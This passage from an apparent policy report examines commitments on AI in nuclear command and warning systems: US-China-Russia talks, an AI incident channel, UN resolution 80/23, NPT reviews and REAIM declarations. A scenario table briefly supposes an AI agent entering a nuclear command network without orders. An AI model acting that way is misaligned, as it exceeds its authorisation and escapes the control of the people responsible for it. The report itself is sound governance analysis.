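Entanglement would also complicate the promise. If China agreed to leave American warning satellites alone, it would give up a target it might badly want to disable in a conventional war, and it could reasonably ask for something in return. None of the texts discusses that bargain.

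The proposals to prohibit cyberattacks would not cover a satellite that manoeuvres close to another, because the manoeuvre does not involve breaking into a network. None of the texts sets rules for automatic collision avoidance, software that labels another country's satellite as hostile, or interceptors in orbit that must fire before a human can approve the shot. Jiang's paper on Chinese perspectives at least names commercial constellations such as Starlink as a subject for research, partly because weaknesses in private companies' networks could spread to nuclear facilities.

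Su and colleagues' rules of conduct would be the easiest of these ideas to adapt. Other countries can often observe a satellite's approach, unlike a change in its software, and a rule could set a minimum distance or require notice without mentioning AI.

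## What have the United States, China and Russia agreed in direct talks?

The three largest nuclear powers have taken up only the least demanding measures in these proposals. The American and Chinese presidents have said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November 2026 Russia joined them in promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the text does not mention AI. None of these commitments limits the software a country can install in its warning or command systems.

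### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them at a summit in California. The two delegations issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement, and neither account contained a promise about nuclear weapons. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology.

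In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide on nuclear use, as the United States, the United Kingdom and France had done. Xi agreed to a version of this when he met Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout quoted by Lonergan. They also called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI, without specifying what that would require.

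Because the sentence on nuclear weapons does not contain the word "AI", it would rule out a launch system that follows a fixed checklist, such as the fully automatic version of Perimeter, as well as one that uses machine learning. It is hard to say how much the Geneva talks contributed to the sentence, since neither leader was giving up a system he was known to want. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office in January 2025, so their officials had no regular meeting where they could turn the sentence into a definition or a procedure.

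### A dialogue and a channel

In 2026 economic officials held preparatory talks for the next agreement. On the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to Lonergan, the American side proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would also notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the officials also discussed early warnings of potential threats. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places these exchanges within "consultations on economic and trade issues". That probably explains why a finance minister became the main American spokesman on military AI.

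Both governments announced the results after the visit ended on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints a passage from each announcement, the American one from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one from the State Council, China's cabinet. The passages match closely but not completely. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a channel for "SI incidents" and a next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", a channel for "AI incidents" and a next exchange "in November 2026". Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently counted the New York talks as an earlier one.

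The two sides' different names for AI could cause trouble later. The White House said they had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text still calls it AI. The difference won't matter if both terms mean the same thing, but AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The software that applies alert thresholds in a warning centre is not such a system, so an officer who found a fault in it might reasonably doubt that it was an "SI incident".

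A few hours before the White House published its text, Kelly and colleagues described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Parallel passages in the governments' separate announcements now commit them to set something up, but these passages are not a signed agreement with terms that either side could cite in a dispute.

### What is known about the channel

The two passages state the channel's purpose but give almost no other detail. They do not specify which offices will staff it, what counts as an incident, how quickly each side must answer or whether the two sides will test the line. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. By contrast, the 1963 hotline agreement had an annex describing the circuits and equipment.

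In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He still spoke of the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

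A "serious" incident will be difficult to define. With a low threshold, a government would have to report every AI agent that strayed into a foreign network. Officials would be reluctant to reveal so many failures, and those receiving the reports might stop paying attention. With a high threshold, a government might not know that an incident was serious until the other side had already reacted. One solution would be to report anything that the other side could mistake for an attack, whatever its cause.

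The Treasury negotiated the channel but may not run it. If it does, economic officials would have to pass a message about a false missile alarm to military commanders when there might be less than half an hour to act. The governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A military line might reach the right officers sooner, so it may be more useful in a nuclear false alarm. It is unclear how the two lines would work together.

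### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him putting it in three ways:

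- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- The technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These promises differ greatly in scope. The first would cover an air-defence battery that picks its own targets, or an interceptor in orbit. The other two would cover only "major" actions, which Bessent did not define. He may have been speaking loosely on television, but a military lawyer would need to know which version the presidents had accepted.

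All three versions cover more than the 2024 statement because they extend beyond nuclear weapons. But two of them set a weaker standard, because a human can be "involved" without being in control. Suppose a leader switched on an automatic launch system during a crisis, as Soviet officials once considered, and the system later fired by itself. The leader could argue that a human had been involved. It would be harder, though not impossible, to argue that humans had kept control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

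The Chinese account is different. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two presidents agreed, and does not mention military decisions, the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Xi had said at the White House two months earlier, on 24 September, that "AI must be kept under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so his words in Shenzhen are weak evidence of a new agreement.

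Chinese officials chose not to describe human control of AI as something the two sides had agreed. They did use that language elsewhere in the same Xinhua text, which reports that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi uses "strategic stability" here for the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan, not just for nuclear forces.

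That omission does not prove that Bessent invented the agreement, since a Chinese readout can evidently understate what the leaders accepted. In September the foreign ministry presented preventing the misuse of AI as a suggestion by Xi. Within days, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, listed it among the things the two leaders had agreed, as The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports.

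The American texts do not settle the matter either. The September passage on the dialogue and the channel contains no promise about humans in military decisions, so Bessent's account goes further than the text. Eight days after the White House presented the results of the trip in *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

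*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, is a weaker source. It reports that the leaders agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and that Trump described a conversation about superintelligence that did not go into a specific definition. All of this is much more consistent with two presidents agreeing in general terms that people should stay in charge than with a rule that their armed forces could apply.

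### The exchange due in November

It is also unclear whether the next meeting of the AI dialogue happened on time. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called the meeting a "round", which suggests a meeting of officials with its own agenda. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

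The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and the White House could count their conversation as the exchange it had promised "by November". But two leaders at a summit are unlikely to have compared testing methods in detail. It is unclear whether officials held a separate round, or whether it produced anything.

The agenda Bessent described would be useful to both governments, but it concerns commercial models before their release more than software in warning centres. Where armed forces adapt commercial models, as the United States already does for some purposes, a shared method for testing whether deceptive data can fool a model could also help with military systems. His description does not suggest that officials would discuss military systems directly.

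### The declaration with Putin

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, PBS News' *Trump's Asia reset* (2026) described it as "historic three-way nuclear talks". The three leaders issued a one-page declaration with four points, only the last of which concerns nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The Kremlin also published it, according to *Россия, США и Китай приняли декларацию по итогам трехсторонних переговоров* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

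The first three points deal with reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the powers of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They add that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The declaration does not mention AI, space, command systems or early warning. It does not specify a date, place or participants for the dialogue. It also does not mention limits on nuclear forces, although New START had expired nine months earlier.

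Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, thinks the document should probably be discarded. It repeats a vow about nuclear war that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985, and Croucher points out that it names no current war. The criticism of the vow is fair, especially as the leaders of the P5 states had already repeated the vow in January 2022.

But the sentence about a dialogue is more significant. In 2020 China refused to join American and Russian talks on arms control. It has now promised, with Xi's own approval, to discuss nuclear risks with both countries. That is a real change of position, even though China has promised only to talk. The promise has no date attached, so any of the three could quietly drop it.

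AI would fit easily into such a dialogue, because a false alarm is a nuclear risk whatever software produces it. Officials could add the subject without changing the declaration. Russia took no part in the Lima statement, so an obvious first step would be to ask it to accept the same sentence on human control. The other half of the agenda, stopping other countries from getting the bomb, might get in the way, because the three nuclear powers may find it much more comfortable to discuss than faults in their own warning systems.

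### What the promises leave out

The table applies the commitments to six possible events. The entries for the incident channel are informed guesses, because its rules are not public.

| Event | Lima statement, 2024 | Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it | US-Chinese incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer orders a nuclear launch by itself | Rules it out | Rules it out | Probably too late to help |
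| A president orders a launch after a false warning from AI | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it | Could help if someone calls before the launch |
| An AI adviser leaves out a peaceful option | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it | Unlikely to apply |
| A commander approves a conventional strike on a satellite that also serves nuclear forces | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it | Unlikely to apply |
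| An AI agent enters a nuclear command network without orders | Does not apply | May apply, depending on the version | The clearest reason to call |
| A satellite automatically moves close to another country's warning satellite | Does not apply | May apply, depending on the version | Applies if both sides see it as an AI incident |

The second row is the most important because the leaders' promises protect a president's authority to decide but do not ensure that the president's information is right. If warning software reported an attack that was not happening and a president retaliated, the launch would comply with everything the leaders have promised.

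A similar gap exists where conventional and nuclear systems are entangled. An American commander could approve an AI-selected strike on a Chinese radar that is also used to detect nuclear missiles and still satisfy even the broadest version of what Bessent described.

The promises are still useful. They rule out the simplest way for a machine to start a nuclear war, and officials can cite them if a contractor or a general proposes automatic retaliation. A promise about warning systems would need a separate rule, such as requiring two independent sources to confirm a warning. The United States already follows that rule, so it could easily make the promise. China may find it harder if it has fewer kinds of sensors.

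### Could the talks lead to more?

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. If she is right, they should be judged by whether they make each side more transparent to the other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She expects the two governments to keep competing hard, but argues that they share a concern about AI's role in nuclear decisions. As evidence, she cites a 2021 position paper in which China recognised that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and damage strategic stability.

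This classification is right, and it answers the complaint that the channel restrains nobody. But it also makes the details more important than the announcement, because a hotline without agreed procedures builds little confidence. Lonergan notes that China sees the security risks of AI partly as risks to the Communist Party's rule, so the two governments could disagree even about what counts as an "incident". Chinese officials might want to use the channel to complain about a foreign model that spreads political material, while American officials might regard that as ordinary free speech.

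Some developments are encouraging. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The principle of human control has also survived a change of American president, since both Biden's readout and Bessent's interview start from it. CBS News reports that analysts valued the September summit mainly for its working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. Officials who meet regularly can work on details that presidents don't have time for, such as what counts as an incident.

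The Chinese and US armed forces already hold annual talks on maritime safety, which offer a modest model for an AI channel. Their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the same week as the Shenzhen summit. According to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), they reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. The Chinese defence ministry's summary does not mention AI, but the arrangement has written rules, an annual review and officers who know the subject, all of which an AI channel would need. The officers could begin with AI at sea, by discussing how a crew should react to an uncrewed vessel that does not answer its radio.

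The Geneva meeting in 2024 was supposed to begin a series, but no second round followed under Biden. In July 2024 China also suspended separate arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan, which shows that a dialogue that depends on good relations may stop just when the two countries need it.

Rivalry over AI also makes detailed talks between the United States and China harder. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* reports that Trump has been reluctant to add new guardrails and vowed in his APEC speech to block "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent insists that the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition". The presidents did discuss AI despite the chip restrictions,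 which partly supports him. But competition is much harder to keep out of an exchange about how each side's warning software fails than out of a general promise.

More meetings are therefore likely, and a working incident channel is plausible. Limits on AI in warning or decision support are much further off, because the leaders have announced nothing that suggests they are planning them. A good early sign would be a published list of incidents that each side must report and the name of a military office that can be reached at any hour. The officers who met in Shanghai have already agreed on an agenda for 2027, while the September passages on the AI dialogue set no date beyond November 2026.

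## Which international forums could take up AI in nuclear systems, and what have they done?

The direct talks between the United States, China and Russia leave out France, the United Kingdom, the other four nuclear-armed states and every country without nuclear weapons. Those governments need a wider forum, and about ten forums could arguably take up the subject. The forums where any nuclear power can block a decision have agreed on almost nothing about AI. Those that vote by majority or let each government decide whether to endorse a text have produced more demanding language, but nuclear-armed states can ignore it.

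### Five governments behind closed doors

The P5 process is an obvious place to start because its members are the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers. They first met as a group in London in 2009 and take turns as coordinator. The process has no treaty, secretariat or voting rule, so all five must agree before they publish anything. They have published a glossary of nuclear terms and the January 2022 statement that a nuclear war must never be fought. Since Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, they have met mostly at working level.

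The P5 have issued no joint commitment on AI in NC3, and nothing public about their autumn 2026 consultations suggests that this has changed. In his 2024 appeal to China and Russia, Paul Dean of the State Department said a promise of human control from the P5 would be very welcome. China later made its promise only to the United States.

The most realistic next step, though a small one, is therefore for the P5 to issue the Lima sentence jointly. They could do this if Russia accepted it, as the other four already have in substance. The promise would then no longer depend on relations between Washington and Beijing, and it would cover Russia, the one country known to have considered a fully automatic launch system. The five could also add "human control" to their glossary, but this would be harder because they would have to agree on a definition.

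Confidentiality is the main advantage of the process and its main weakness. Officials can discuss a false alarm more frankly if the press won't report what they say, but other governments cannot tell whether the five are discussing AI seriously, or at all. The group also does not include India and Pakistan, which fought a war in 2025.

### What have the Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews produced?

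The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all parties, including the five with nuclear weapons, promise to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The parties review the treaty roughly every five years and adopt a final document by consensus, so any one government can block it. Russia did so in 2022 over wording about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

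The most important text on AI to come out of these reviews was a joint paper on responsible practices for nuclear powers, which did not need consensus. France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted it shortly before the 2022 conference. In it, they promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

The word "informing" makes this promise much broader than the Lima statement, because early warning and decision support both inform a decision. If a warning centre passed a model's output straight to a president, with no officer checking it, and the president made the final choice, this would not break the Lima statement but would arguably break the promise.

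The rest of the sentence is less precise. "Involvement" could mean as little as an officer forwarding a message, and the three governments decide for themselves which actions are "critical". None has published a list of these actions. The sentence also states only their own policy, which the other parties to the treaty did not negotiate or adopt.

The 2026 NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed document, so no wording on AI from its drafts became a commitment. According to Perry World House, the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, and the parties still could not agree. AI had become prominent enough in the review cycle that the Arms Control Association published a full article on the subject, *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

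The next review conference is due in about 2031, with preparatory meetings before then. Consensus on AI is unlikely, since the forum has failed to reach consensus three times in a row. National reports are a better prospect. Nuclear powers already submit reports on their policies to these meetings, and each could add a page listing the NC3 functions that require a human decision. No other government could veto that page, and non-nuclear states could question the nuclear powers about it in public.

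### The Conference on Disarmament

All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-country body that meets in Geneva. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) notes that the General Assembly calls it the "sole multilateral disarmament negotiating forum". In principle, governments would negotiate a treaty on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) there.

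The Conference on Disarmament has not negotiated a treaty since 1996, when it finished most of the work on the nuclear test ban. Its members need consensus even to adopt a programme of work. In 2009 they adopted one that included talks on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, but Pakistan then prevented the talks from starting. Any of the 65 members, including all nine nuclear-armed states, could block a proposal on AI in the same way.

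The Conference has therefore produced no rule on AI in NC3 and probably won't soon. It could hold informal discussions where specialists explain how warning systems fail and delegations describe their national policies. These would be worthwhile mainly because they would include all nine nuclear-armed states, which few other permanent bodies would bring together. Four of the nine, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, take no part in the P5 process.

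### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

The UN General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each, so no single state can block a resolution. But its resolutions on disarmament are only recommendations. In autumn 2025 Mexico proposed one on AI in nuclear command, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks.

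The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence...* opens with nine paragraphs of preamble. The first three place the subject within nuclear disarmament by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons guarantees against their use, recalling a 1978 call for proposals to prevent nuclear war, and stressing that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. The fourth notes that states are putting AI into a growing range of military systems.

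The fifth and sixth paragraphs set out the dangers. AI could reduce human control, distort the information leaders rely on and shorten the time they have to act, especially when they are deciding whether to launch. AI systems can also malfunction, be hacked or produce "hallucinations", which are false outputs presented with confidence. The sixth paragraph adds "cognitive and automation biases" but describes them as affecting training data and algorithms. This slip matters in practice because the officers who read the output would need training to counter these biases even if engineers removed every error from the data.

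The next two paragraphs cite promises that nuclear powers have already made. One takes note of the Lima statement and urges others to make similar declarations. The other quotes the 2022 wording on "informing and executing" decisions, but attributes it only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States co-wrote the 2022 paper. The ninth paragraph is the only one favourable to AI. It suggests that AI could help verify disarmament, but does not mention better early warning or more reliable communications.

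Four operative paragraphs follow, which contain what the Assembly wants done.

Paragraph 1 "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". This is the broadest wording in any of the official texts. It covers whole systems, not just the launch decision, and the word "including" means it also applies to automation that follows fixed rules. It does not ban AI, and because it does not define control or oversight, a government could claim to comply if an officer merely watched a screen.

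**Paragraph 2** asks nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that NC3 systems with AI will remain under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to put these policies into practice and tell relevant forums how they have done so. This is the most useful paragraph, because anyone can check whether a government has published a policy. But states would report voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", which lets them withhold almost anything. The paragraph also does not address India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan if "nuclear-weapon State" has the same meaning here as in the NPT, which limits the term to countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

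Paragraph 2 also depends on what counts as AI, which the resolution does not define. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a research school in Singapore, take the term to mean systems trained on data, not those that follow programmed rules. On that reading, a government whose warning system uses only fixed alert thresholds would have nothing to publish under paragraph 2, though paragraph 1 would still apply.

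Paragraph 3 stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and assigns the work to existing disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums "within their respective mandates". It creates no new body and names no existing one, so no particular body is responsible for starting the work.

**Paragraph 4** puts the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session, in 2026.

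### Who voted for it, and what came next?

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the nuclear-armed states voted in favour, including the four whose promises the preamble quotes. Their reasons included bad timing and the lack of any mention of AI's benefits for NC3.

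On the same day, the Assembly adopted a milder resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. France, the United Kingdom, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed that resolution nor abstained on it. The nuclear resolution got 49 fewer votes in favour and nearly nine times as many abstentions. Many of the extra abstentions probably came from allies that rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence and were willing to discuss military AI but not to make a demand of the United States.

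Mennesson and Harjani see the vote as an attempt by the nuclear powers to guard against new expectations, but still consider the resolution a key platform for dialogue. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, is more reserved, calling the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. "Platform" overstates the role of an item on one year's agenda. The resolution's lasting contribution is more likely to be paragraph 2, which gives other governments and journalists a specific document to ask for.

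The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, was due to meet from 5 October to 6 November 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's page *General Assembly First Committee Eighty-First Session* (2026). It is unclear whether Mexico or anyone else proposed a successor to resolution 80/23 and, if so, how governments voted. The agenda item guaranteed a chance for debate but did not require a new text.

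The Assembly's work on military AI could be a model for a good successor. The UN secretary-general published a report on that subject in June 2025, and governments met in Geneva a year later to discuss it. A similar report on NC3 could print the nuclear powers' policies side by side, with a blank page for any government that had not sent one. It would require only a majority vote, and even a government that voted against it might rather describe its policy than leave its page blank.

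### The demand from the nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons outright for its 75 parties. Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. Twenty-six countries attended as signatories and 46 as observers.

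The declaration therefore has wide support but binds none of the states it addresses. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced nuclear powers anyway. She cited a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law that expanded compensation for test victims. But both measures deal with past tests, and governments can make such concessions much more easily than they can explain how a warning system works today.

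The treaty's supporters may have more effect by educating other diplomats. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that at a campaign event before the conference, Braulio Fausto of Mexico's UN mission described AI's dangers but also acknowledged possible benefits, such as identifying threats more accurately. A future resolution that acknowledged those benefits would answer one of the objections that France, the United Kingdom and the United States made to Mexico's text, and their response would show whether that objection was sincere.

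### Why doesn't the convention on conventional weapons cover nuclear arms?

The longest-running UN talks on military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. One of its protocols bans blinding lasers. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea is a party, and decisions require consensus.

The convention limits weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The nuclear powers wanted nuclear arms handled separately, and the negotiators confined the treaty to conventional weapons, even though nuclear weapons may seem to fit that description best. The talks deal with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Software that reports a missile launch to a president is not a weapon, so the talks would not cover it even if the treaty extended to nuclear arms.

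The talks could still affect nuclear risk where conventional and nuclear systems are entangled. The convention covers autonomous drones with conventional warheads, and such a drone might attack a radar that also warns of nuclear missiles. A rule limiting the kinds of targets these drones may choose could prohibit attacks on such radars, but to apply it, states would have to tell their enemies which radars have this role.

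Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set the end of the year as the deadline. Russia was stalling as the week drew to a close, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The wording leaves open whether any accord would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

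This happened in a forum where most governments want rules. In December 2025 the General Assembly had adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records almost the same support for the latest one. If so many governments cannot overcome a few objections to rules on drones, a similar campaign on nuclear command is unlikely to do better under the same procedure. Over the next two years, the parties might at least agree on what human control of a weapon requires. Nuclear specialists could borrow parts of that definition, such as what an operator must know before approving an attack.

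### A sentence that disappeared and came back

Two other efforts let willing governments go ahead without the rest. The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the United States wrote a Political Declaration on the same subject. Neither is a treaty. The organisers draft a text and each government decides whether to endorse it, so no government has a veto, but any that dislikes the text can stay out.

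The United States presented its declaration at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023. That version repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word, so any state endorsing it would have agreed that humans should control the actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision. The final version, of November 2023, left out the nuclear clause, which some non-nuclear states had seen as legitimising nuclear use.

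Some of the remaining provisions could apply to nuclear systems. Under these, senior officials should oversee uses of AI with serious consequences, and militaries should test their systems, train users to resist automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. These would be sensible rules for a warning centre, but a government could follow all of them and still give a machine a larger role in nuclear decisions than the February version allowed.

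The Blueprint for Action from the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, restored the sentence calling for human control of actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. It added the phrase "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which addressed much of the earlier objection. About 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, including the United States, but China did not. Human control over the launch decision was probably not the reason, since Xi accepted it two months later. The blueprint's broader wording may have been an obstacle, though that is a guess.

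The table follows the promise from one text to the next.

| Text | What humans should control | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper for the NPT review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | France, United Kingdom, United States |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | The same actions | United States, as its author |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | No nuclear clause | More than 50 states |
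| REAIM blueprint, September 2024 | The same actions as in 2022 | About 60 states, but not China or Russia |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | China, United States |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Whole NC3 systems, with or without AI | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed |

Support for REAIM has since fallen. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. The United States and China, which had both endorsed the first summit's text, declined. The Political Declaration has also lost momentum, because the United States, which wrote it, now opposes most international texts on military AI.

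Both efforts are still useful for practical work. Middle powers such as South Korea, the Netherlands and Canada buy AI for their armed forces and have nuclear-armed allies. Their officers could run exercises on how a conventional targeting system might confuse a nuclear rival, and publish the lessons. REAIM could also keep the Seoul sentence in its texts, so that a future American or Chinese government could endorse it without new negotiations.

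### Three days in Geneva

The milder General Assembly resolution of December 2025 led to the first UN meeting devoted to AI in the military domain. Governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Any UN member could attend, but the meeting had no power to make decisions. The United States, which had warned that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime", did not attend.

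*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that most of the discussion was about conventional war, including the American use of Maven in Iran. Some participants warned about AI in nuclear command, and many insisted that humans must make any decision on using nuclear weapons. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary exchange of information. Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to anything binding. Participants agreed on little beyond the need to keep talking, and South Korea's ambassador suggested using the following months to prepare ideas for the General Assembly.

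In an informal exchange, delegations can discuss a crisis that involves both nuclear and conventional weapons, which they cannot do in formal negotiations on either. They could spend a day of a future round on a single scenario, such as an AI-assisted conventional strike on a satellite that also warns of nuclear attack. They would not need to agree on anything, but some would probably discover that their own militaries did not know how they would respond. Without the United States present, however, the others would have to guess how the country with the best-documented military AI would respond.

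The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has tried to include all the major powers by staying further from negotiation. In summer 2026 it set up a centre on AI, peace and security with money from all of the P5, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). It planned to launch a forum on military AI for officials, companies and researchers in October. UNIDIR's director, Geiss, said the margin for human judgement was narrowing, "including in the nuclear domain", but was vague about what the forum would do.

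Russia and the United States voted against both AI resolutions but are paying for this work, although funding a research centre does not commit a government to its conclusions. UNIDIR could use their support to compare how the five describe human control in their own documents, and could also bring in the companies whose models militaries adapt. Perry World House points out that these companies' commercial testing standards are already partly public, which makes them easier to discuss than a classified system.

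### Who is missing, and does it help to have so many forums?

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states missing | Other limits on membership or scope |
|---|---|---|
| P5 process | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | No non-nuclear states |
| NPT reviews | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Almost every other state belongs |
| Conference on Disarmament | None | About two-thirds of UN members |
| General Assembly | None | All UN members can vote, but cannot bind each other |
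| Nuclear ban treaty | All nine | Most allies of nuclear powers |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | North Korea | Nuclear weapons are outside its scope |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | China, Russia and the United States, among others | 50 of the 85 countries present did not endorse it |
| Political Declaration | China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia, among others | Most African, Asian and Latin American states |
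| UN exchange on military AI, 2026 | The United States, among others | Open to all UN members, but decides nothing |

Only the General Assembly and the Conference on Disarmament include all nine nuclear-armed states. The Assembly cannot bind them, and the Conference needs their consent to act. No existing forum can therefore impose limits on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, so governments that want limits have to persuade the nuclear powers wherever they can.

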